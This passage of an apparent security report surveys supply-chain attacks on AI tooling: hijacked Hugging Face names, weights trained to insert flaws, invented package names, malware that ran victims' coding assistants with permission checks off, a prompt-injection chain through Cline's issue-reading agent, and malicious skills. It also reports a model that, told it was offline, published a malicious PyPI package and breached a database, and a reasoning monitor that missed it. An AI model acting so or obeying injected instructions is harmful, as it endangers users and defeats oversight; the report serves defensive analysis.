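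Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make the list of permitted functions more precise. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a harmless model would need, and blocks the rest. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted mode.

The restricted mode refused 95 ordinary models, all from four libraries, including Ultralytics and pyannote. Users of those libraries would benefit most from a tailored list of permitted functions. Such a list still can't guarantee safety, because an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that had done so.

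### When a model's address changes hands

A model's address on Hugging Face is an account name followed by a model name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. Many programs download a model by that address alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, show in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could take over an address that people already trust.

Hugging Face lets anyone register the name of a deleted account. An attacker can take the name and upload a malicious model under the old model's name. Programs that load the model from that address fail while the account is missing, so somebody may notice and investigate. The programs start working again once the attacker uploads the replacement.

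The change is harder to notice if the owner first transferred the model to another account, perhaps after a merger or a change of name. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working even after the owner deletes the old account. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model at the old address, Hugging Face serves that model instead of redirecting. Users see no interruption, so they have no obvious reason to check.

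Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model that would open a connection to their servers. When they deployed these models, they gained access to the environments running them. The Google environment was a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing owners and blocking their deployment.

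These were demonstrations, but Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable addresses in thousands of open-source projects. This attack falls between compromise and impersonation, because the address is genuine but the publisher has changed. Switching a repository to safetensors would not protect its users after a takeover, since the new owner decides which files to upload. Pinning the model to an exact commit is more useful, because the attacker's new repository would not contain that commit and the download should fail.

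Users also have to trust the hub itself. In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Harmful weights in a safe file

An attacker could train an open coding model to add a security flaw whenever a request mentions a particular company, then publish the new weights as safetensors with an ordinary chat template and no loading code. Every scanner described above could work correctly and still pass this model, because the file contains no malicious code. The harmful behaviour comes from the values of the weights, which nobody can read as they would a script.

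A file scan can show that the format is valid and that nobody has appended a program. A difference between a model's weights and the original's isn't proof of tampering, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. As with packages, the published hash will match a harmful file if the publisher trained the model to misbehave or an intruder tampered with it inside the laboratory before release.

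The problem with the poisoned GGUF models was easier to fix than the one in this case because the instructions were in the chat template, which a person can read and replace. Düzgün released a tool that rebuilds such a file with a clean template and leaves the weights unchanged. If the misbehaviour is in the weights, replacing the template won't reliably remove it.

Researchers have also hidden malware in model weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that stored it in the least significant digits. A separate program has to extract and run the malware, whereas a model trained to misbehave needs only the right prompt.

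Testers look for trained misbehaviour by running the model and studying its answers. They may find a flaw that appears often, but they can easily miss one that depends on a phrase they never try. The possible damage depends on what the model can do. In a chat window, a bad answer harms only someone who acts on it. A coding agent might run a harmful command as soon as the model writes it, even though that command was nowhere in the downloaded file. Requiring a person to approve commands, or running the agent in an isolated environment, can limit the damage even if nobody has detected the problem in the weights.

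## AI agents that choose, install and publish packages

A coding agent that needs to read a spreadsheet can pick a package, write the install command and run it. If the developer lets it run commands without asking, the package may be installed before anyone reads its name. When an editor plugin brought LiteLLM onto Callum McMahon's laptop, a programmer had already chosen that dependency. A coding agent can instead take a package name straight from a language model, which may get it wrong.

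### Invented package names

Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. Normally this does little harm, because pip reports that it can't find the package and the developer or agent tries another. But an attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, collect the invented package names and publish malware under one of them. When a developer or agent next tries to install a package by that name at a model's suggestion, pip installs the malware instead of reporting an error.

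Security researchers use the term slopsquatting for publishing malicious packages under names that AI models invent. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attack resembles impersonation, and pinning doesn't stop either one, but slopsquatters may have no real package to imitate. The attack is also cheap. Uploads to PyPI and npm are free, and neither registry reviews a new user's first one. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) estimates that his survey of the names five models invent cost about $1,160 in model queries.

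The standard measurement comes from older models. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) tested 16 models on programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. About half the tasks came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then checked each name against full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

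The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, named nonexistent packages much less often than the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open model's rate was 13.63%.

An attacker who registers an invented package name needs models to produce that name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so a filter for near-identical spellings would miss most of them.

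### Rates on newer models

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same tasks to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

| | Models in the 2024 paper | Models tested in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 16 | 5 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of package names, commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.6 to 5.0% |
| Invented share of package names, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (one model) |
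| Language with the higher rate | JavaScript | Python |
| Distinct invented names | 205,474 | 2,282 |

The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for the one leading open model tested, but the commercial rate has barely changed. Small differences between the columns mean little because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install and import statements and didn't ask the models follow-up questions.

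All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of models from four companies. Registries already block some of these names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the PyPI names on an earlier, longer version of his list.

Smaller models still often invent package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them tiny, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. The highest rates partly reflect how researchers count. In that study, the rate rose to 32.3% if modules that come with Python were counted as nonexistent packages. Churilov's own earlier figures were about a quarter higher, mainly because he had counted correct import statements as errors when the module's name differed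 from the package's.

### Evidence of exploitation

Attackers appear to have taken up the idea slowly. When Churilov checked the registries again in November 2026, 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had been registered. One of the 25 contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and a third was described by its publisher as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22 or so.

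He had also accidentally published his list of shared names in April. The exposed names had no more registrations than the others, although the groups were so small that he could have detected only a large effect.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the test. npm has replaced 13 of these with its own placeholders so that attackers can't reuse the names. It isn't clear that the original attackers were targeting language models, since people have long published malware under misleading names.

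Spracklen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a researcher, Lanyado, registered an invented package name, and people downloaded the package and added it to other projects. The attack can therefore work, but neither study identifies a victim. Neither tested agents that search the registry before choosing a package, and Churilov notes that searching could eliminate invented names. An agent may invent fewer names than a model working from memory, but the ones it does invent are more likely to go straight into an install command.

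### Malware that used the victim's assistant

Harm from compromised packages is better documented. On 26 August 2025 attackers poisoned Nx, a JavaScript build tool with 4.6 million weekly downloads, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account, explains that the attackers stole Nx's publishing token through a pwn request, using commands hidden in a pull request's title. It puts the exposure window at four hours, while StepSecurity puts it at five hours and 20 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*.

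The malware collected tokens and environment variables, and also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission checks turned off and asked it, in plain English, to list files that might contain secrets. It then published what it had gathered in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. StepSecurity called the attack the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools.

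The assistants contributed little to the theft. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found from the leaked data that about half the victims had at least one of the three assistants. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because it was restricted by default to the project's own folder. In many other cases the assistant searched only the folder that held Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

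The AI search succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the search produced, whereas the first phase of the attack leaked more than 2,000.

Most of the damage came from ordinary stolen tokens, which the attackers used to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first set of repositories. An assistant released since then might search better or refuse more often, so the low success rate in 2025 is a poor guide to how well the same trick would work now.

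### Malware in assistants' settings

The settings files that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm planted in May 2026 used ordinary features of coding tools. Claude Code lets a project specify a command to run whenever a session begins, and VS Code can run one when someone opens the project's folder. Developers use these features to set up projects, but the worm's commands in both tools fetch the credential stealer again and look for more projects on the machine to infect. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* explains that the Claude Code command runs before the user has typed anything.

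Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* notes that these settings also survive a reboot. OpenSourceMalware traces the VS Code part of the technique to an earlier campaign that researchers had documented in more than 1,900 public repositories. Mini Shai-Hulud wrote the VS Code file to as many as 50 branches of each repository it could reach and added the equivalent for Claude Code.

In June 2026 a campaign called Miasma extended the technique to more assistants. According to Forkast, an attacker used a contributor's account to add five files to Azure/durabletask, a Microsoft repository. The files targeted four coding assistants, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. ComplexDiscovery reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June, after attackers had compromised the durabletask project a second time. Opening an infected project in a targeted assistant is enough for this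 kind of attack to work, even if the victim doesn't install a package.

Some tools ask whether the user trusts a project before they run its commands. This offers limited protection from a worm that puts its files in repositories belonging to the victim's colleagues. Flaws in the tools can also increase the risk. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that could cause the software behind Amazon Q to automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files once the user had trusted the project.

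### Compromised assistants: Amazon Q and Cline

A coding assistant is also software that developers download and update, and it usually has permission to read and change their files. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q's official extension for VS Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the build system had a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to commit code to the source repository, and the next release automatically included that code.

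AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that a syntax error had kept the code from running. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the code was a wiper, a program that deletes data, and was deliberately defective as a warning about Amazon's security. SC Media reports both accounts, which are compatible. Whether or not the error was deliberate, the release process had let the code reach customers.

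Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had an AI agent in its own build pipeline. From December 2025 Claude read each new issue that anyone posted on the project's GitHub page and could run commands while doing so. Rizwan (2026), in *Unauthorized Cline CLI npm publish on February 17, 2026*, explains how this exposed Cline's publishing tokens:

1. An attacker could write an issue whose title contained instructions for Claude. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a model may treat text it was asked to read as a command.
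2. Claude would then run the attacker's code on the machine handling the issue. That job had few permissions, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job.
3. The attacker could replace files in the cache, and the release job would load them the next time it ran.
4. The attacker's code would then be running in a job that could read the publishing tokens.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. Its developers then removed the AI workflow within half an hour and began replacing their tokens, but they deleted the wrong npm token. They believed they had finished because npm's management page for the organisation showed no active tokens.

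Eight days later, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. Rizwan describes the harm as low, which is fair, but an attacker could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer.

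Rizwan compares the arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands in the pipeline. Cline's agent gave strangers a new way to exploit an existing weakness. The attack on TanStack three months later also used a stranger's contribution and a poisoned cache, but it involved no AI agent.

### Connectors and skills

Agents also have kinds of dependency that ordinary programs don't. One is the connector, a program that gives an agent access to an outside service, often through the Model Context Protocol. An email connector, for example, handles every message the agent sends.

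The publisher of the npm package postmark-mcp advertised it as a way to connect agents to Postmark, an email delivery service that had no involvement in the package. The publisher released 15 clean versions, then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. The change took one line, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, and the package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

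A developer who read the code of an early version would have found nothing wrong with it. Pinning that version would have kept out the malicious code added later, even though the package was a fake from the start. The attacker did not need to steal passwords, because users had already given the connector access to their email.

Skills are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular task. The scripts run on the user's machine with the user's full permissions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They identified 4,287 as suspicious, ran those in isolated environments containing fake credentials and reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630 of the skills collected. One attacker was behind 54% of the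 malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

Some of the malicious skills stole credentials with scripts, as a poisoned package would. Others used written instructions to steer the agent into unsafe actions, and a scanner that checks only code would miss those instructions.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, another public collection, and classifies most of them as familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. This setting makes attacks easier to hide, because an agent setting up a project has plausible reasons to read credentials and run commands, so theft can look like part of the task. After a single use, one of the skills made every later session of the agent fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

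Attackers can also replace skills easily. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, reports that attackers often upload many skills at once and republish the same skill under new names.

### A model that published malware

In 2026 an AI model also carried out the publishing side of an attack. Anthropic describes the incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. The company was testing Claude Mythos 5 in a security exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

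The model opened a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first treated this as closer to an operational failure because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the model had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

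In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide its actions, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to attack anything. The test also lacked the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. The package was still as dangerous to PyPI's users as one uploaded by a human attacker.

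### Whether agents can check packages instead

Agents can read code much faster than people, so they could examine each package before installing it. AI scanners have already found malware that people had missed. *MalSkills* (2026) describes an automated scan that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills. Two researchers confirmed 400 of those as malicious, including 262 in three registries that already had security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a scan of 134,934 skills that found 82 with malicious code hidden behind a legitimate-looking function.

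No team could read that many skills by hand. But about a third of the first scan's warnings were false, so a person still had to review the warnings. An agent that rejected every skill the scan flagged would reject some harmless ones, which may be acceptable when it can choose another.

Speed is a further advantage. Gooding and colleagues, who work for Socket, write that the company's AI scanner quickly flagged the malicious Nx releases, but Socket sells the scanner and has an interest in the claim. Claude Code also helped McMahon trace the LiteLLM malware in March 2026, after first dismissing it as harmless.

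Having models check their own package choices reduces invented names only slightly. In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, three of four models could tell real package names from invented ones more than 75% of the time. Yet when two models checked their answers and tried again, their rates of invented names fell only from 16.1% to 13.0% and from 26.3% to 25.5%. Supplying real package names before the model answers works better. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that this cut the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%.

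*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented package names while the model is still writing its answer. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can get past any check against a registry by registering the invented name first. A useful check would also have to consider who published the package, how long it has existed and whether other developers rely on it. Even that would not have caught postmark-mcp, which became malicious only in its sixteenth version.

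A model that monitors an agent can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably.

The Tensorlake release showed that the timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy. If an agent waits before accepting new versions, other people's scanners have more time to detect malicious ones, and the agent doesn't need to judge the code itself.

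## Why AI packages are being compromised more often

Attackers have compromised AI packages far more often in 2026 than in earlier years. Of the cases in this report, one dates from 2024 (Ultralytics), one from 2025 (the Amazon Q extension) and eight from 2026. In 2026 attackers compromised Cline in February, LiteLLM in March, PyTorch Lightning in April, Mistral AI and Guardrails AI in May, Mastra (a JavaScript framework for building AI agents) in June, Tensorlake in October, and LiteLLM again two weeks later. These counts cover well-known incidents and don't come from a survey. Attacks on packages of every kind rose over the same period, which probably explains more of the increase than any special interest in AI.

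### Counts of malicious packages

Most counts of malicious packages come from companies that sell protection against them. These companies agree that the number rose in 2025 but disagree on how much. The figures below come from GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, Business Standard (citing Kaspersky), Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026, citing ReversingLabs) and Endor Labs' *npm account takeovers are a growing malware trend*. Google's *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) gives the increase recorded by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

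| Who counted | What it sells | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Antivirus and other security software | 14,197 | 19,484 | 37% |
| GitHub (npm only) | Code hosting and security tools | 4,268 | 7,197 | 69% |
| ReversingLabs | Malware detection | Not stated | More than 10,000 | 73% |
| OpenSSF | Nothing (a non-profit) | Not stated | Not stated | 1,444% |
| Endor Labs (npm only) | Supply-chain security tools | About 80 | 1,241 | 15.3-fold |

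Sonatype, which sells a firewall that blocks them, reports by far the largest total of malicious packages. Its *Open Source Malware at the Gate* reports more than 454,600 new ones in 2025. Almost nine in ten appeared in the last three months of the year, and one automated campaign, IndonesianFoods, produced 169,538 of them. The campaign published a new npm package every seven seconds, partly to exploit a scheme that pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency.

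Most of the packages in Sonatype's total could not have stolen anyone's keys. Sonatype classes 55.9% as abuse of the registry, such as spam, and 27.5% as unwanted, such as empty packages. Only 3.9% stole secrets, or about 4,400 packages a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Sonatype (2026) counted 21,764 new packages, of which about 4,200 stole secrets. The number of new packages that steal secrets, which is the measure closest to the attacks on AI packages, had therefore not risen by the end of March.

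The rise seems to have come in the spring. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* lists about 4,100 secret-stealing packages on PyPI and NuGet (Microsoft's registry for .NET), excluding any on npm.

The trend on PyPI matters most here because so many AI libraries are written in Python. Open Source For You's *Npm Leads Open Source Security Crisis While Malware And Secret Leaks Climb* reports that ReversingLabs' detections there fell from 1,575 in 2024 to 891 in 2025. But OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* found that PyPI malware grew again between January and May 2026, and proportionally faster than npm malware.

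### Fakes and hijacked packages

Attackers created most of the packages in each of these totals themselves. Endor Labs calls account takeovers a "minute percentage" of malware attacks. OpenSourceMalware found that takeovers made up less than 10% of its weekly reports for most of the first quarter of 2026, then jumped with the Trivy attack in March and surged in May. It attributes to TeamPCP 64% of the malicious packages in the May surge that had more than 10,000 weekly downloads, and 84% of those with more than a million.

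Phoenix Security's *The acceleration curve* gives a very different split, labeling about 51% of its records as hijacked packages. That would mean nearly 240,000 hijackings. The two Shai-Hulud waves of 2025, among the largest attacks known, together compromised just over 1,000 packages, so the label must include many records that aren't real takeovers.

Counting campaigns avoids some of this trouble, because a worm that poisons 200 packages counts once. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* gives these figures:

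| Period | Campaigns | Malicious packages indexed |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2024 | 6 | 30 |
| 2025 | 14 | 111 |
| 1 January to 7 June 2026 | 37 | 497 |

One worm accounted for 226 of the 346 packages indexed in May 2026. Phoenix Security, which sells a package scanner, concedes that it had limited visibility before 2025, and its July update suggests that this affected its counts. The company counted 52 campaigns in 2026 up to 15 July, which it says is 1.5 times the number for all of 2025. That implies about 35 campaigns in 2025 rather than 14, so the company had evidently found more old campaigns since the earlier count. Even with the higher figure for 2025, the monthly rate nearly tripled in 2026.

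### Did attackers choose LiteLLM for its keys?

Attackers may be targeting AI tools for the keys these tools hold. This would explain the rise only if attackers want the keys and choose AI packages in order to get them. Since the attacks of March 2026, security companies have argued about whether attackers choose AI packages for that reason.

Kiran Raj of Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, called the pattern in TeamPCP's choice of victims "deliberate." Trend Micro writes that the campaign "did not specifically target AI infrastructure" and that LiteLLM was caught up as the attack spread through developer tools.

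These views differ only on whether the attackers singled out LiteLLM or used a token they happened to find. Raj says TeamPCP chose tools that run near valuable credentials, and his other two examples, Trivy and Checkmarx's KICS, are security scanners. So he doesn't claim that the group was after AI as such.

According to Trend Micro, the attackers registered a domain resembling LiteLLM's about a day before the attack, to receive the stolen data. They would have done this whatever their reason for choosing the package, so it doesn't explain why they chose it. Their malware took keys for AI models, but it also searched for the wallets of ten cryptocurrencies and specifically targeted servers that help run the Solana network. The next package they poisoned was Telnyx's SDK, which is for telephone services.

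Nobody has published a list of the publishing tokens that TeamPCP held in March, which would largely settle whether the group chose LiteLLM deliberately. If it had hundreds of tokens and used LiteLLM's within days, that would suggest a deliberate choice, but if it had only a few, it may have used LiteLLM's just because it was available.

A May 2026 campaign called TrapDoor provides better evidence of deliberate targeting. Phoenix Security reports that the attackers proposed changes to three AI projects, LangChain, Langflow and Browser Use. The changes added files with hidden instructions telling coding assistants to collect a developer's secrets. The attackers clearly selected those projects, though they also published 34 malicious packages across three registries.

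Developers of all kinds now keep keys to AI services on their machines, so attackers who want those keys don't have to compromise an AI package. IronWorm, which spread through 37 npm packages in June 2026, searched for the keys of eight AI providers as well as cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Demand for AI keys therefore gives attackers a reason to target developers in general, and a weaker reason to prefer those who use AI libraries.

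### The market for stolen AI access

Stolen AI keys are worth money because large models are expensive to run and the account holder is billed for the use. LLMjacking means using or reselling AI models through another person's stolen account or keys. A thief first checks which models the stolen credentials can reach, and can then use those models directly or sell access through a proxy, a server that forwards paying customers' requests under the victim's account. This traffic looks like the victim's own to the model provider.

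Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 calls the practice "token jacking". According to Business Standard, Unit 42 found resellers offering access through proxies known as "transfer stations", often at a steep discount, and victims who had run up millions of dollars in charges before anyone noticed. Raj Shastrakar, who heads Unit 42 in India, says that to encourage experiments, companies often give developers' accounts high spending limits and permission to create new keys. A thief with that permission may be able to create keys that still work after the victim revokes the stolen one.

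The October attack on LiteLLM shows how quickly attackers can move towards this market. Martin reports that, within about four and a half hours of the malicious upload, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. Wiz said this matched the pattern of LLMjacking. The testing is evidence that the attacker intended to sell access, but it doesn't show that any sale took place. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

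The credentials the attacker tested were for ordinary cloud accounts, which could have come from almost any developer's machine. The major cloud companies all sell access to AI models, so a stolen cloud account is now worth something to an LLMjacker even if its owner has never used AI.

Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP also made money by selling stolen credentials directly or working with ransomware and extortion groups. In some incidents Google investigated, the group tried to use compromised AI software to reach the rest of the victim's network.

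### AI packages among those hit on 11 May

AI packages were a small share of those poisoned in the Mini Shai-Hulud attack of 11 May 2026, which is rough evidence that attackers are not mainly interested in AI. Of the 172 or so poisoned packages, five (about 3%) came from Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. Even if all of the roughly 28 packages from smaller publishers were AI tools, AI packages would make up less than a fifth of the total.

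On npm, the worm spread to whichever packages the stolen credentials gave it access to. UiPath alone had 13 times as many poisoned packages as the two AI companies combined, which is what one would expect if AI packages were simply caught in a wider attack.

Unlike on npm, both of the packages hit on PyPI were AI packages, but two are too few to show whether the attackers preferred AI packages or hit them by chance. Only about 1.6% of PyPI's projects are packages for building with language models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A person may well have chosen these two, because the worm did not publish the compromised versions in its usual way. But the attackers could choose only among projects whose credentials they had, and one of the two belonged to a company the npm attack had already hit.

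Other large attacks of 2026 had little to do with AI. The August worm that began with the keyv package reached hundreds of npm packages, some with more than 150 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026). Phoenix Security's spring list includes packages from Red Hat and the password manager Bitwarden.

### TeamPCP and the arrests in Perth

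TeamPCP emerged in late 2025, and Phoenix Security links it to 19 of the 59 campaigns in its first count. It appears to be a loose group. Google analyst Austin Larsen calls it "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with one clear centre (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thinks its members are motivated by a mix of money, disruption, attention and ideology. He adds that language models now help such people turn a published technique into a working campaign, which used to take much more skill. If he is right, AI has contributed to attacks on every kind of package.

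In May 2026 TeamPCP released its worm's source code and announced a contest, offering $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest supply-chain attack carried out with the worm. It scored entries by the weekly and monthly downloads of the packages they compromised, with no extra credit for AI packages. TeamPCP also said it would buy any useful access that contestants gained. Phoenix Security reports that copycat packages soon followed. Since then, finding the worm's code in a package has been poor evidence that TeamPCP put it there.

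On 27 August 2026, police in Perth announced charges against two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. The Australian Federal Police allege that both belonged to a syndicate that inserted malicious code into open-source software and used it to steal credentials, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). KrebsOnSecurity reports that the men were charged with 14 offences in total.

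The FBI's representative called one of the two men the "alleged leader" of TeamPCP. When a reporter asked the Australian police about this, their spokesperson said only that they would allege both men were members.

One of the suspects, whom KrebsOnSecurity identifies as the group's spokesperson, had already said in a July interview that he stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, just before the attack on LiteLLM, and that at least one other person had since taken over. He put his total earnings at about $20,000. This account clearly serves his interests, and nothing public confirms it. The FBI's representative dated TeamPCP's large-scale attack to March 2026 but declined to name the software involved. The announcement therefore doesn't establish who attacked LiteLLM or why, and no court had yet tested the allegations.

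Attacks on AI packages continued after the arrests. Tensorlake and LiteLLM were both attacked in October, and LiteLLM's attacker was still unidentified when Martin reported on the case.

### North Korean groups and Mastra

In June 2026, attackers hijacked the real packages of the Mastra framework and added a malicious dependency called `easy-day-js`. According to Sonatype, anyone who then installed Mastra also installed and ran `easy-day-js`. The suspected attackers are a North Korean group.

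North Korean hackers were attacking developers well before agent frameworks were worth attacking. In 2025, Sonatype identified more than 800 packages that it links to Lazarus, the best-known North Korean group, and 97% of them were on npm. Nearly 43% had names referring to common developer tools, such as React and Tailwind, which are used to build websites. About 64% stole secrets, and almost all downloaded more malware.

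They usually want money, often in cryptocurrency. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a theft of about $1.4 billion that reportedly began when North Korean hackers compromised one developer's machine. Vanderlee and Carrera also blame a North Korean group for the March 2026 attack on Axios, a general-purpose JavaScript package. Mastra could have attracted attackers simply because it was a popular package on the machines of developers with access to something valuable.

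AI coding agents can also make these groups' attacks easier, even when the target is still cryptocurrency. Vanderlee and Carrera cite a case in which North Korean hackers uploaded malicious packages with cryptocurrency themes, and an AI coding agent helped add one to a legitimate trading project.

More than one group is behind the surge in attacks on open-source software. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blames a North Korean group, but in its first count Phoenix Security attributed nine campaigns to North Korean hackers and more than twice as many to TeamPCP.

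### More AI packages, with more users

AI packages have also become more common, so any attack on developers in general is likely to affect more of them. According to a daily.dev summary of JFrog's 2026 report, organisations manage 47% more AI packages than a year before. JFrog sells tools for managing and scanning packages, so it has an interest in reporting growth, but the number has almost certainly risen.

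Attackers have good reason to favour popular packages, as TeamPCP's contest rules show. Another reason, according to OpenSourceMalware, is that registries tend to remove malicious versions of well-known packages quickly, so a hijacker needs as many installations as possible in a short time. LiteLLM was popular enough to be a tempting target regardless of its function.

Known compromises of AI packages rose from one in 2025 to eight in 2026. Use of AI packages grew by 47%, which is too little to explain the rise on its own. Campaigns overall also nearly tripled, and together the two increases would lead us to expect roughly four AI compromises in 2026. With numbers this small, the difference between four and eight could easily be chance, but it could also partly reflect deliberate targeting.

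### Young projects and weak controls

Many AI projects come from young companies, changed quickly, and became important before their security caught up. LiteLLM and Cline are two examples. LiteLLM had an exposed token in March and an unrevoked key in October, and Cline deleted the wrong token.

Weak controls would explain why AI packages in particular are being compromised, though, only if they were weaker than other projects' controls. Sonatype argues that machine-learning teams have not learned security lessons that are standard elsewhere, and often download libraries and models from unofficial sources. It offers no comparison with other teams, and downloading from unofficial sources concerns the people who install packages more than those who publish them.

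Older and better-funded organisations made much the same mistakes. Aqua Security, a security company, did not fully replace Trivy's credentials. GitHub lost about 3,800 internal repositories in May 2026 after an employee installed a poisoned editor extension. PyTorch Lightning relied on a long-lived token, but so did Nx, which is not an AI project. Weak controls help explain why particular attacks succeeded, but it is not known whether they are more common in AI, because nobody has compared the release pipelines of AI projects with those of equally popular non-AI projects.

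### More scanners

Some of the measured increase comes from people looking harder for malware. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, the company extended its malware warnings in 2026 from npm alone to eight ecosystems, including PyPI, by importing OpenSSF's shared reports. Counts of GitHub's warnings will therefore show a jump in Python malware that year even if attackers' activity doesn't change.

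The counts also overlap. GitHub contributes to the OpenSSF collection and supplied more than half of the new npm reports added there each month, so when both totals rise, part of the increase comes from the same reports. Some reports are also wrong, and OpenSSF keeps a separate folder for those it has withdrawn.

Better detection probably explains much less of the rise in hijackings of popular packages than of the rise in obscure fakes, which can go unnoticed on a registry for a long time. Vanderlee and Carrera note that attacks on open-source packages are noisy once under way, and the worms of 2025 and 2026 published their victims' secrets in thousands of public repositories. A similar attack in 2023 would have been hard to miss, though a quieter one might have escaped notice, as the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 nearly did.

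## What AI laboratories can lose

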